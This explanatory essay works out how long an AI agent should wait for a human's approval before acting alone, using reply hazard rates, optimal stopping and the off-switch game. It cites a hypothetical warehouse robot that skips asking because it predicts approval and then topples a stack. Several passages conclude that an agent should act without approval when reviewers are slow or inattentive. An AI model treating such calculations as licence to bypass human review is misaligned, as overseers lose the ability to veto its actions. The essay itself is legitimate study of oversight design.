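# How long an agent should wait for a human reply: reply hazard rates and finite timeouts

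## What is an agent choosing when it waits for a human reply?

An AI agent is a program that carries out multi-step tasks on a person's behalf, such as writing software, planning a trip or buying supplies. Some steps need a human's input first, because the agent lacks information or because a mistake would be expensive. The human is often busy with something else. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives a typical case from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. One agent is writing a program that reports each day's sales and needs to know which time zone to use for the end of the day. Another is programming a checkout and needs to know whether customers may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both agents have paused until the same person replies.

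An agent waiting for a human reply can keep waiting, take the planned step without an answer, or drop that step. How long it should wait depends on the harm a mistake would cause, the harm the delay causes, and how likely the person is to reply soon.

Take an agent that has written a fix for an online shop and has asked an engineer for permission to release it. If the fix is sound, releasing it is worth B = 100, in whatever unit the shop counts. With probability p = 0.1 the fix has a fault, and releasing it causes a loss of L = 500. Each hour of waiting costs c = 2, because other work cannot start until the release, and later payoffs lose value at r = 1% per hour. The value of acting alone, without any reply, is

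A = (1 − p)B − pL = 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40.

Dropping the fix is worth zero. The stopping payoff G is the larger of A and zero, and the agent can get it at any moment by no longer waiting for a reply. Here G = 40, so an agent with nobody to ask would release the fix, and one such release in ten would do damage. If p were 0.2, A would be −20 and G would be zero, so the agent would do better to drop the fix.

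### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard model of an agent that asks first. A robot that aims to do what is best for a human is considering an action. The human knows how much the action is worth to her, but the robot is unsure. The robot moves first and can act directly, switch itself off for a payoff of zero, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets the action go ahead or switches the robot off.

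If the human is rational, meaning that she blocks the action exactly when it would leave her worse off, then waiting is never worse than the better of the other two moves, and it is strictly better whenever the action might turn out either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the basic theorem in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected payoff of someone who can choose how to use it. Here, the human's veto is information about whether the action is good.

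They also work out the size of the gain. It is the smaller of two quantities: what the action brings on average through its good cases, and what it loses on average through its bad ones. For the shop's fix these are 0.9 × 100 = 90 and 0.1 × 500 = 50, so the veto is worth 50. The payoffs give the same answer. With a perfect reviewer, a sound fix goes out and a faulty one does not, so the value of a reply is

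V = (1 − p)B = 90,

and V − G = 90 − 40 = 50. That difference is exactly pL, the expected loss that the reviewer removes.

This gain comes entirely from the link between the human's decision and the action's value. If an engineer approved or refused by tossing a coin, the expected value would fall from the 40 of acting alone to 20, and the agent would do better not to ask. Real reviewers fall between a coin toss and perfect judgment, and one who misses some faults lowers V.

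A rational human can also be the wrong person to decide if the agent has information she lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a small example about deleting files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The agent holds code that is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on 1.0, or modern code, which works only on 2.0, and only the agent knows which. Code that works has a utility of 3 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. Modern code crashes a 1.0 machine, for a utility of −5, while legacy code fails harmlessly on a 2.0 machine, for a utility of −1.

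If the agent always asks, the human does best to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on 1.0, and the pair's average payoff is 1. If the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 7/4. Always deferring therefore lowers their average payoff by 3/4, even though both reason correctly. Garber and colleagues also prove that if the agent's observations add nothing to the human's, always deferring is again among the best policies.

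*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a worse outcome of the same gap. A warehouse robot detects that a shelf bracket is about to give way. The operator cannot see this and puts the chance of such a hazard at 30%. The robot's planned grasp is therefore worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 to her, and she would approve it. The robot predicts her approval, so it does not ask, and it topples the stack. If both had treated a question from the robot as a warning, the robot would have asked and she would have stopped the grasp. The shop example avoids these problems by assuming that the engineer can see everything about the fix that the agent can.

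The original game also assumes that an action the human approves is worth exactly as much as it would have been had the robot acted at once, so the robot loses nothing by waiting. This assumption matters more here. Freedman and Gleave (2022) drop it in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider family of games in which a machine learns a human's goals by working with her.) They point out that the human spends time and effort on each question and that the robot has to wait while she thinks. When the game accounts for this, the robot's best choice is sometimes to take an action of uncertain value without asking. They suggest that people may want this from a household assistant that would otherwise ask permission to pick up every mug.

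Later versions of the game add a penalty for communication. Tong's is 100 for each question in the warehouse. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies how a penalty on the human's messages changes the best strategy. The agent can weigh a penalty like this once, before it asks. With delay, the agent doesn't know in advance how much it will lose by waiting, it may never get an answer, and it can stop waiting at any time, so the decision to ask becomes a decision about how long to wait.

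### Replies that take time

The reply time T is the random time from the request to the human's answer, and it is infinite if the human never answers. Suppose the shop has a log of 100 earlier requests. Engineers answered 40 of them in the first hour and 15 more in the second, and they never answered 5.

The survival function S(t) is the probability that no reply has come by time t. In the log, S(1) = 0.60, S(2) = 0.45, and S(t) never falls below 0.05.

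The hazard rate h(t) is the chance per unit time that a reply comes now, given that none has come so far. Of the hundred requests, 60 were still open after the first hour, and engineers answered 15 of those in the second. A steady hazard of about 0.29 per hour produces that result. It is slightly more than 15/60, or 0.25, because the pool of open requests shrinks during the hour. An agent still waiting when the second hour begins has a 15 in 60 chance of a reply during that hour, because only the requests still open at that point count.

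*Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains that the survival function S(t) and the hazard rate can each be computed from the other. If H(t) is the total hazard from zero to t, then S(t) = e^(−H(t)). In the paper's medical examples, the hazard of death is roughly constant for healthy people, rises over time for leukaemia patients, falls for patients recovering from surgery, and rises and then falls for tuberculosis patients. The hazard of a reply could follow any of these patterns.

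If the hazard rate of a reply is constant, the wait is memoryless, meaning that the remaining wait doesn't depend on how long the agent has already waited. At a hazard rate of 0.5 per hour, the average wait is two hours, and an agent that has already waited four hours should still expect to wait two more on average.

The discount rate r is the rate at which a payoff loses value as it is delayed. At 1% per hour, a payoff of 90 that arrives a day from now is worth about 71 at the moment of the request. The rate includes the chance per unit time that the opportunity lapses. If the fix loses 0.4% of its value each hour, and there is a 0.6% chance each hour that another team's work makes it pointless, the two add up to a discount rate of 1% per hour.

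The waiting cost c is the direct cost of each unit of waiting, so three hours at c = 2 cost 6 before discounting. Wang and colleagues separate this from the cost of interrupting the human and the cost of her time in answering. The separation is useful here too, because the interruption has already happened once the agent sends its question, and only future costs can affect how long it should wait.

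A timeout, τ, is a time fixed in advance at which the agent stops waiting if no reply has come. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) gives a notation for plans with timeouts, devised for software assistants that rescheduled meetings in a research group. In the plan H(5)A, the human (H) has five minutes to decide, and after that the agent (A) decides.

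With these terms, the shop's agent can evaluate a three-hour wait. After discounting and waiting costs, a reply at the end of the third hour is worth about 81.4 at the time of the request. Three hours of silence followed by release without approval are worth about 32.9, while releasing at once is worth 40. By waiting, the agent risks losing about 7 for a chance to gain about 41, and the hazard rate determines how likely that gain is.

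### Why one number is enough

An agent waiting for a human reply can decide at the start how long to wait if no reply comes, so its choice reduces to a timeout. Suppose it plans instead to wait an hour, re-estimate the chance of a reply, and then decide whether to wait another hour. If the reply comes during the first hour, the agent follows it and has nothing left to decide. If it doesn't, the agent has observed only an hour of silence. It could have worked out at the start what it would conclude from that silence, and so could have made the second decision then too. The same reasoning applies to every later moment.

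At hour 3, a future in which the reply comes at hour 5 looks identical to the agent to one in which it comes at hour 50, so a rule that stops at hour 3 in one must also stop at hour 3 in the other. Any rule therefore has a single timeout τ, which is the first moment it stops if no reply has come. If the rule stops immediately, τ is zero, and if it never stops, τ is infinite.

Gushchin (2020), in *Single jump filtrations and local martingales*, proves the general version for any setting in which all the randomness appears at a single random time. If a rule uses only what has happened so far and can stop before that random time, it does so at one fixed time. Choosing randomly among several timeouts does not help either, because the result is worth the average of their values, which cannot exceed the largest.

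Queueing theorists use the same simplification for callers on hold. In Mandelbaum and Shimkin (2000), *A model for rational abandonments from invisible queues*, customers cannot see the queue or learn their place in it, so a customer's whole policy is how long she will wait before hanging up.

The agent also gains nothing by reconsidering its timeout partway through the wait. What it has already lost by waiting is the same whatever it does next, and a constant discount rate shrinks all the remaining payoffs by the same factor. If a timeout of eight hours was best at the start, then after three hours without a reply, waiting up to five more is still best.

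The argument assumes that the agent learns nothing while it waits except that no reply has come. If it could also receive a read receipt, an out-of-office message or a colleague's partial answer, the best stopping time would depend on which of these had arrived. The agents that Wang and colleagues model can search old records while their question is pending. Each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed, so the best policy depends on how many have failed. Learning that the opportunity has lapsed doesn't affect the argument, because nothing is left to decide. Silence may also be evidence about whether the action is sound. That would change the payoff from acting at hour 3, but the agent could foresee the change, so a single stopping time would still describe its policy.

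The value of a policy with timeout τ then has two parts:

J(τ) = ∫₀^τ e^(−rt) S(t) [h(t)V − c] dt + e^(−rτ) S(τ) G.

The integral covers the time spent waiting. The agent is still waiting at time t with probability S(t), and while it waits, it receives a reply worth V at rate h(t) and loses value at rate c. The last term is the payoff from stopping, which the agent receives only if no reply arrives by τ. Scerri and colleagues calculate the value of their plans from the same two parts, using general functions for the quality of each party's decision and for the loss from delay. If the engineer's hazard were a steady 0.5 per hour, a three-hour timeout would give J(3) ≈ 74.7, compared with J(0) = 40 for releasing the fix at once. Whether a slightly longer timeout would increase J further depends on how the hazard at that point compares with a threshold set by the payoffs and the loss from delay.

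## When is a little more waiting worth its cost?

The value J(τ) of a timeout τ has three parts: the payoff from replies that come before τ, the waiting costs up to that point, and the stopping payoff if no reply has come by τ.

For the shop's agent, with a steady hazard of 0.5 per hour and a three-hour timeout, replies contribute 69.1, waiting costs subtract 3.1, and releasing the fix without approval adds 8.7, which gives the earlier total of 74.7. Whether a slightly later timeout would be better depends on how fast each part changes with τ.

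### The derivative of J

Suppose the agent extends its timeout slightly beyond τ. It is still waiting at τ with probability S(τ), and if it is, a reply worth V arrives at rate h(τ). Extending the timeout therefore raises the expected discounted value of a reply at the rate e^(−rτ) S(τ) h(τ)V and the expected discounted waiting cost at the rate e^(−rτ) S(τ)c.

The third part of J is the stopping payoff's contribution, e^(−rτ) S(τ)G. It shrinks as τ grows because delay discounts the payoff at rate r and because a reply is more likely to come first, in which case the agent never collects G. Since S(τ) falls at the rate h(τ)S(τ), the product rule gives a derivative of −e^(−rτ) S(τ)[r + h(τ)]G.

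Adding the three rates and collecting the terms in h(τ) gives

J′(τ) = e^(−rτ) S(τ) [h(τ)(V − G) − (rG + c)].

The factor in front of the brackets is positive as long as the agent might still be waiting at τ. The sign of J′ is therefore the sign of the bracket, and a little more waiting pays when

h(t)(V − G) > rG + c.

The left side is the expected gain per hour of waiting, since replies come at rate h(t) and a reply raises the agent's payoff from G to V. The right side is the loss per hour of waiting, which is rG from discounting, because the agent could have G now, plus a direct loss of c.

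The discount rate multiplies G but not V because the interval is short. A reply six minutes from now is worth slightly less than V, but the agent bears that loss only if a reply comes in those six minutes. Both the loss and its probability are small, so the expected loss is negligible. The loss on G is nearly certain, because in most short intervals no reply comes.

### The threshold hazard

If V is greater than G, dividing by V − G gives the threshold hazard h*, at which a little more waiting exactly pays for itself:

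h* = (rG + c)/(V − G).

For the shop, rG is 0.01 × 40 = 0.4 per hour, c is 2 and V − G is 50, so

h* = (0.4 + 2)/50 = 0.048 per hour.

At this hazard, the chance of a reply in the next hour is a little under 5%. If the hazard stayed there, the average wait would be about 21 hours. The threshold is low because the reviewer's answer is worth 50 and an hour's delay loses only 2.4. In the shop's log of earlier requests, the hazard was about 0.51 per hour in the first hour and 0.29 in the second, roughly ten and six times the threshold. An agent that released the fix after one hour without a reply would therefore give up too early.

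The threshold h* doesn't depend on how long the agent has already waited. As long as V, G, r and c stay the same, only the hazard changes as the wait goes on. A larger loss from a mistake or a different discount rate would change the threshold.

If V is no greater than G, the agent should stop waiting at once, however quickly the human replies. This is the case when the engineer decides by tossing a coin.

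The same balance appears in *Infinitesimal Look-Ahead Stopping Rules* (Ross, 1969), where the reward for stopping is N, the number of events so far. Events arrive at a rate μ(t) that never rises. With discount rate r and waiting cost c, it is best to stop as soon as μ(t) ≤ rN + c. This is the agent's rule with G = N and V − G = 1, since each new event adds 1 to the reward.

Microsoft engineers derived a version without discounting for Azure, the company's cloud service, where a control program reboots a server that has been silent for too long. Some silent servers recover without help, so a reboot can waste time, but so can waiting for a server that will not recover. In *Optimizing Waiting Thresholds Within A State Machine*, Pandey, Chang and colleagues (2018) differentiated the expected downtime and found that the best threshold is where the hazard of recovery equals one divided by the reboot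 time. If a reboot takes 15 minutes, waiting longer reduces expected downtime only while a silent server's recovery rate is above one per 15 minutes.

Their result follows from h* if the payoff is the negative of the downtime. Each minute of waiting adds a minute of downtime, so c = 1, and r is zero. A server that recovers avoids the whole reboot, so V − G is the reboot time. Azure used a ten-minute threshold for every server, for historical reasons, and Pandey and colleagues estimated that switching to the best threshold could cut total downtime by 10%.

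### Best and worst crossings

J′ is zero wherever the hazard equals h*, but such a point can be either the best timeout in its neighbourhood or the worst. To tell which, write the derivative as

J′(τ) = e^(−rτ) S(τ)(V − G)[h(τ) − h*]

and differentiate again. At a crossing the last bracket is zero, so the only term left is the one in which the bracket itself is differentiated:

J″(τ) = e^(−rτ) S(τ)(V − G)h′(τ).

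Since V − G is positive, J″ has the same sign as the slope of the hazard. Where the hazard falls through h*, J″ is negative and the timeout is a local maximum of J, because waiting is worthwhile just before that point but not just after. Where the hazard rises through h*, J″ is positive and the timeout is a local minimum. An agent that stops there has waited through a period when a reply was too unlikely to justify waiting, and leaves just as one becomes likely enough.

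If the hazard touches h* and turns back, its slope there is zero, so the slope test can't classify the point. J′ has the same sign on both sides, so the point is neither a local maximum nor a local minimum of J. If the hazard jumps across h*, it has no slope there, but the signs of J′ before and after the jump still show whether the point is a maximum or a minimum.

A small error in the timeout near a smooth local maximum lowers J only slightly, because J is nearly flat there. Pandey and colleagues found this for their servers and suggested using the freedom to penalise very long outages for any single machine. A sudden drop in the hazard leaves less room for error. If an engineer leaves the office at six, J has a sharp peak at six, and waiting longer loses the full rG + c per hour from the first minute.

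### Why the rule is only local

The sign of J′ shows whether a slightly later timeout is better. It doesn't show whether a much later one is.

Suppose the shop's engineer is in a meeting for three hours after the request and cannot reply. She then works at her desk for five hours, with a hazard of 0.5 per hour, and after that goes on leave and never replies. The hazard rises through 0.048 at hour 3 and falls through it at hour 8. The four timeouts to compare are these:

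| Timeout | Value at the time of the request |
|---|---|
| Stop at once | 40.0 |
| 3 hours (local worst) | 32.9 |
| 8 hours (local best) | 72.6 |
| Wait indefinitely | 54.4 |

The hazard is zero at the moment of the request, so an agent that considered only the next moment would release the fix at once. It would get 40 and miss a plan worth 72.6. Waiting indefinitely is worse than the eight-hour timeout, because an agent with no answer by hour 8 would keep losing 2 an hour waiting for a reply that cannot come.

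Now suppose the engineer is at her desk for only 15 minutes after the meeting. The hazard still falls through h* when she leaves, so a timeout of three and a quarter hours is still a local optimum. But it is worth only 38.1, less than the 40 from releasing the fix immediately, because the short period in which a reply is likely doesn't make up for the three hours of waiting before it. Waiting would be worthwhile only if she were at her desk for at least about 21 minutes.

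Mandelbaum and Shimkin find the same pattern for callers on hold. Their model has no discounting and hanging up is worth nothing, so the threshold is the cost of waiting divided by the value of the service. If the hazard of an answer rises and then falls, crossing the threshold on the way down, the best plan is to hang up either immediately or at that crossing, and never at the earlier crossing on the way up.

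Waiting indefinitely needs a separate check because it may be better than every finite timeout. If the engineer stays at her desk after the meeting and never goes on leave, the hazard never falls back through h*. Longer timeouts then bring J closer to 75.9 without reaching it. A search for crossings would find only the one at hour 3, which is the worst timeout.

*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a textbook chapter, gives a starker example with no discounting. The payoff is 1 for stopping at once, 1/2 for stopping one step later, then 1/3, and so on, but 2 for never stopping. Each extra step lowers the payoff from stopping, yet the best plan is never to stop. This jump in payoff at infinity cannot happen in the shop, because discounting shrinks a very late stopping payoff to almost nothing. The value of waiting indefinitely there is the limit of J(τ) as τ grows.

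If waiting a moment longer and then stopping beats stopping now, the agent should continue, because at least one plan that continues is better than stopping. The local rule can therefore err only by stopping too soon. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* gives an example with payoffs of 1 for stopping now, 0 after one step, 2 after two steps and 0 from then on. Someone who looks one step ahead stops and gets 1, while someone who looks two steps ahead waits and gets 2.

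The local rule is also right about stopping if, once it calls for stopping, it would do so at every later time. Ross proves this for continuous-time processes under some technical conditions. For the agent, the condition requires the hazard to stay below h* once it has fallen below it. The best timeout is then the first time the hazard falls to h*.

A similar condition applies when the agents that Wang and colleagues model search old records for missing information. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the records contain the information, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if they do. The first search has a 25% chance of success. After one failure, the next search has about a 17% chance, and after two, 10%. Wang and colleagues multiply this chance by an upper bound on what a success could save. Once the product is no greater than the cost of a search, the agent can stop searching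 for good, because later searches are even less likely to succeed. The bound is loose, so the best policy may stop sooner.

Ross also offers a broader test for cases where the hazard may rise again. It compares stopping now with waiting for every fixed length of further time. In many problems this test is incomplete, because a better plan might adapt to what happens along the way. But an agent that learns only that no reply has come can choose only among fixed timeouts, and the test covers all of them.

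### Walking or waiting for a bus

The same calculation settles how long a traveller should wait for a bus before walking to her destination, if she doesn't know when the next one will come. Morton (2008), in *A Note on Walking Versus Waiting*, considers this question for a traveller who wants to arrive as early as possible on average.

Let walking take time w and the bus ride take time b, and suppose she will wait until τ. If the bus comes at time t before τ, her journey takes t + b. Otherwise it takes τ + w. Her expected journey time is

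∫₀^τ (t + b) h(t)S(t) dt + S(τ)(τ + w),

and its derivative is S(τ)[1 − h(τ)(w − b)]. The 1 is the minute she loses by waiting another minute. The other term is the chance that the bus comes in that minute, multiplied by the time it would save her. She should therefore keep waiting while the hazard is above 1/(w − b), or one over the time saved by riding. Morton likewise states his solution in terms of a function analogous to the hazard rate in reliability theory, the study of when equipment fails.

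If the walk takes 30 minutes and the ride takes 10, catching the bus saves 20 minutes, so the threshold is 1/20 per minute. A traveller who thinks the bus has a 10% chance of coming in the next minute should stay, since she risks one minute for an average saving of two. At 2%, the average saving is only 0.4 minutes, so walking now is better than waiting one more minute and then walking. Like the agent, she must still consider whether the bus will become more likely later.

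Morton's note extends the analysis in *Walk versus Wait* (2008), by Chen, Kominers and Sinnott. They used the same expected journey time, but set it equal to the time needed to walk and called the solution an "optimal waiting time". That solution is a break-even point, the wait at which the traveller does exactly as well as if she had walked at once. The best wait is the one that minimises the expected journey time.

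The difference is large in Chen and colleagues' example, where the bus is equally likely to come at any moment up to some latest time. Their equation gives a break-even wait of twice the difference between that latest time and the time saved by riding. (The printed solution has a plus sign where the previous line requires a minus.) With a latest time of 30 minutes and the journey times above, the break-even wait is 20 minutes, and the journey averages 30 minutes, the same as walking from the start. The worst time to give up is halfway to that point, at 10 minutes, when the average is 31.7 minutes. Staying until the bus comes lowers the average to 25 minutes.

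The two papers also disagree about walking to a later stop and catching the bus there. Chen and colleagues argue that this never helps, but their argument is circular. They define the wait at the second stop as the one that makes waiting there take as long as walking the rest of the way, so their finding that the whole journey takes as long as walking follows from the definition. Morton finds that staying at the first stop is sometimes not the best strategy, even when buses are reasonably frequent. The best choice can depend on how confident the traveller is of catching a bus that overtakes her between stops.

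Arora (2018), in *A Note on Walk versus Wait*, finds further errors in the argument about the second stop. The equations count the distance to that stop twice, use the first stop's arrival times for it, and omit the chance that the bus passes while the traveller is walking. Arora concludes that Chen and colleagues' result still holds. But the corrections don't change the break-even equation, so the argument is still circular.

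The shop's agent would lose a great deal by choosing the timeout at which waiting only breaks even with acting immediately. If the engineer is in a meeting for three hours and then at her desk for five, that timeout is about 3 hours and 21 minutes, and its value is exactly 40, the same as releasing the fix at once. An agent that stopped waiting then would miss the remaining hours at her desk, when the hazard is still ten times the threshold.

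## How do the discount rate and the loss from a mistake move the threshold?

The threshold hazard h* = (rG + c)/(V − G) depends on the action's payoffs through G and V. As long as acting alone is worth something, the stopping payoff G equals A = (1 − p)B − pL. A perfect reviewer's reply is worth V = (1 − p)B, so V − G is pL, the expected loss from a mistake. Substituting these into h* gives

h* = (r(1 − p)B + c)/(pL) − r.

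For the shop's fix this is (0.9 + 2)/50 − 0.01 = 0.048 per hour, the same figure as before.

The formula ends in −r because delay also postpones the expected mistake. If the agent releases the fix an hour later, discounting reduces the expected benefit of 90 by 0.9 and the expected loss of 50 by 0.5, for a net loss of 0.4 per hour. Dividing the 0.5 reduction by pL = 50 gives r.

This holds only if delay shrinks the loss at the same rate as the benefit. Suppose a faulty fix would do 500 of damage no matter when the agent released it, while the benefit of a sound one faded by 1% an hour. The −r term would then drop out, and the threshold at the start of the wait would be 2.9/50 = 0.058.

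### The effect of each quantity

The table shows how the shop's threshold of 0.048 moves when one quantity changes and the others stay the same. An asterisk marks the cases where A is negative, which means the agent would drop the fix if it stopped waiting.

| Quantity | Value in the shop | h* if halved | h* if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rate r | 1% per hour | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Waiting cost c | 2 per hour | 0.028 | 0.088 |
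| Loss from a mistake L | 500 | 0.106 | 0.022* |
| Chance of a mistake p | 0.1 | 0.108 | 0.025* |
| Benefit B | 100 | 0.044* | 0.066 |

A higher discount rate raises the threshold because the agent loses more by delaying a release worth 40 that it could make now. The effect is small here because discounting accounts for only 0.4 of the 2.4 that the shop loses per hour of waiting. Blocked work accounts for the rest, so doubling c raises the threshold far more than doubling r.

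A larger loss from a mistake lowers the threshold. It makes the reviewer's veto more valuable, and it makes releasing the fix less attractive, so the agent gives up less by waiting. A higher chance of a mistake has the same two effects and also makes the fix less likely to be worth anything.

Doubling the benefit B raises the threshold to 0.066, so the agent should be less willing to wait when the fix is more valuable. The reviewer helps only by stopping a faulty fix, which is worth 50 whatever B is, while a larger B increases the loss from each hour of delay.

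If the benefit and the loss both grow tenfold, the threshold falls to 0.012. The part due to discounting stays at 0.008, because the payoff from releasing and the value of the veto grow by the same factor. The part due to the waiting cost falls from 0.04 to 0.004, because the cost of an hour of blocked work stays fixed while the benefit and the loss grow.

A one-off penalty for asking gives a similar ratio. If the operator in Tong's warehouse game treats a question as a warning, the robot should ask when the chance that her priorities would lead her to stop the hazardous grasp is above 100/840, or about 12%, which is the penalty for a question divided by the loss from the grasp. The threshold hazard divides the hourly loss from waiting by the loss avoided, so it is a chance per hour.

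### Opportunities that lapse

The discount rate r can include the chance per hour that the opportunity lapses, because a constant risk of losing a payoff lowers its expected value in the same way as impatience. Suppose payoffs lose value at rate ρ for other reasons and the opportunity lapses at rate λ, independently of when the human replies. The agent can collect a payoff at time t only if the opportunity still exists, which has probability e^(−λt), so the payoff's expected discounted value is its size multiplied by e^(−(ρ+λ)t). Waiting costs also stop when the opportunity lapses, so every term in J(τ) has the same factor, and r = ρ + λ.

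Dasgupta and Maskin illustrate this in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2005) with a blackbird that waits by a raspberry bush for the fruit to ripen. A flock of crows may eat the berries first. If the crows arrive at a constant hazard r, berries that will be worth V at time T are worth e^(−rT)V to the blackbird now. Dasgupta and Maskin treat the energy the bird uses while waiting, and the food it misses elsewhere, as a separate reason to prefer earlier payoffs. The same distinction separates r from c in the shop example.

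Now suppose the fix is for a sale that has a 10% chance per hour of ending, after which nobody will need the fix. The discount rate rises from 1% to 11% per hour, and the threshold rises from 0.048 to (0.11 × 40 + 2)/50 = 0.128. At the new threshold, the average wait for a reply is about eight hours, compared with 21 at the old one.

A constant r assumes that the agent knows the risk of a lapse. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) makes this point about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The usual exponential discount matches a belief that the environment has a known, constant risk. Dasgupta and Maskin describe an earlier model by Peter Sozou in which the risk is constant but unknown, so the longer the payoff survives, the lower the risk probably is.

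Suppose the shop's agent thinks the hourly chance of a lapse is either zero or 10%, with equal probability, and nothing else discounts its payoffs. At the start, its discount rate is 5% and its threshold is 0.08. If the opportunity is still open after ten hours, the probability that the hourly chance is 10% has fallen to about 27%. The discount rate is then 2.7% and the threshold is about 0.062. A single timeout is still enough, but the agent must find it by comparing each hour's hazard with that hour's threshold.

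### The break-even point

Acting alone has zero expected value when pL = (1 − p)B. With the shop's other figures unchanged, this happens when the loss is 900 or when the chance of a mistake is one in six. If either is higher, an agent that stops waiting should drop the action.

Doctors face the same choice when they must decide whether to treat a disease they can't confirm. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates Pauker and Kassirer's classic rule that a doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. For the agent, a sound fix replaces the disease and L replaces H. The agent should release the fix without a reply only if the probability that the fix is sound is above 1/(1 + 100/500), or 83%.

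Past the break-even point, G is zero and the threshold becomes

h* = c/V.

With a perfect reviewer, V is still (1 − p)B, so the shop's threshold is 2/90 = 0.022 per hour. The threshold no longer depends on the loss L, because dropping the fix and getting a correct answer from the engineer both avoid the loss. Raising L from 500 to 900 more than halves the threshold, but beyond that the agent should stop waiting and drop the fix at the same hazard, whether L is 1,000 or 1,000,000.

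The threshold does not depend on the discount rate either. Dropping the fix is worth zero at any time, so delaying it loses nothing. A higher r still makes a late reply worth less, which can matter if the agent must first wait through a period when no reply is possible.

If an agent's action is worth nothing or less without approval, and the agent loses nothing by leaving the question open, the threshold is zero. A hazard can't be negative, so stopping is never better than waiting a little longer, and the agent should never stop waiting. If acting alone is worth something, the threshold is above zero even when leaving the question open loses nothing. The shop's threshold would then be 0.4/50 = 0.008, because the agent would still be putting off a release worth 40.

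A perfect reviewer's veto is worth most at the break-even point. Its value is the smaller of pL and (1 − p)B. As p rises, pL grows and (1 − p)B shrinks, so the smaller of the two peaks where they are equal. In the shop, the threshold falls from 0.048 at p = 0.1 to 0.024 at p = 1/6, then rises to 0.04 at p = 0.5 and 0.2 at p = 0.9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same pattern in the off-switch game, where the robot gains most from deferring when the action's expected value is near zero, and less as that value moves away from zero in either direction.

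An error in estimating L matters most if it puts the agent on the wrong side of this point, and people may disagree about which side is right. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, reviewed studies of when doctors should treat suspected tuberculosis. Calculations from expected outcomes put the threshold at about a 2–3% probability of disease, but most physicians said they would not treat below 20–50%. This may be because they gave more weight to harm from treatment than to harm from untreated disease.

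People who delegate work to an agent may feel the same way about damage from an unapproved action. If the shop's owner weighted such damage at 1.8 times its measured cost, L would be 900, and releasing the fix would be worth no more than dropping it.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

Let the catch rate q be the probability that the human refuses an action that is in fact harmful, and let e be the probability that she refuses a sound one. The value of a reply is then

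V = (1 − p)(1 − e)B − p(1 − q)L,

and the amount it adds to acting alone is

V − A = pqL − (1 − p)eB.

The first term is the loss her correct refusals prevent, and the second is the benefit her wrong refusals forfeit. With q = 1 and e = 0, the difference is pL again.

In the off-switch game, the gain from deferring to a fallible human is either the average saving from her refusals or the average value of the actions she approves, whichever is smaller. In the shop, these are V − A and V. If either is negative, the agent does better not deferring to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that is driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch.

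For the shop, V − A is positive only if e is below about 0.56q. Even an engineer who caught every fault would be worse than no reviewer if she refused more than about 56% of sound fixes. If she caught only a tenth of the faults, that limit would fall to about 5.6%.

An imperfect reviewer also limits the range of risks for which a question is useful. De Rooij and colleagues explain that, in the medical threshold model, an imperfect test is worth running only if the probability of disease lies between two limits. Below the lower limit, even a positive result wouldn't justify treatment, and above the upper one, even a negative result wouldn't rule treatment out. A test that is expensive or itself harmful may not be worth running even between the limits, and the delay while an agent waits for a reply can likewise make a question not worth asking.

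A fallible reviewer also makes the threshold depend on L again past the break-even point. If the engineer misses some faults, a larger loss makes her approval less valuable, while dropping the fix still avoids the whole loss. With q = 89% and e = 3%, the threshold c/V is 0.026 per hour at L = 1,000 and 0.062 at L = 5,000. When L is above about 7,900, V is negative and the agent should drop the fix without waiting.

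### How often people catch a dangerous command

Anthropic has measured a catch rate for people who supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. In auto mode, a classifier that sorts actions into safe and dangerous ones makes most of these permission decisions instead.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor, worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

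The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. It allowed only six that testers had refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

The calculation also needs a wrongful refusal rate, which the experiment doesn't provide. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users refuse 3% of all permission prompts. Some of those refusals must be correct, and the users are not the testers from the experiment, so e = 3% is only an illustration. With the shop's payoffs, it gives these thresholds:

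| Reviewer | Value a reply adds, V − A | Threshold h* per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect (q = 100%, e = 0) | 50 | 0.048 |
| Classifier's catch rate (q = 89%) | 41.8 | 0.057 |
| Testers early in a session (q = 17%) | 5.8 | 0.41 |
| All testers (q = 13.6%) | 4.1 | 0.59 |
| Testers after 50 prompts (q = 5%) | −0.2 | none: stop at once |

Waiting for an engineer as inattentive as the average tester is worthwhile only if the engineer replies at a rate of at least 0.59 per hour. In the shop's log, the hazard was 0.51 in the first hour and 0.29 in the second, so the agent should release the fix at once rather than wait through either hour. A user at the keyboard who usually answers within half a minute has a hazard of about 120 per hour, so waiting for that user is worthwhile even at a catch rate of 13.6%.

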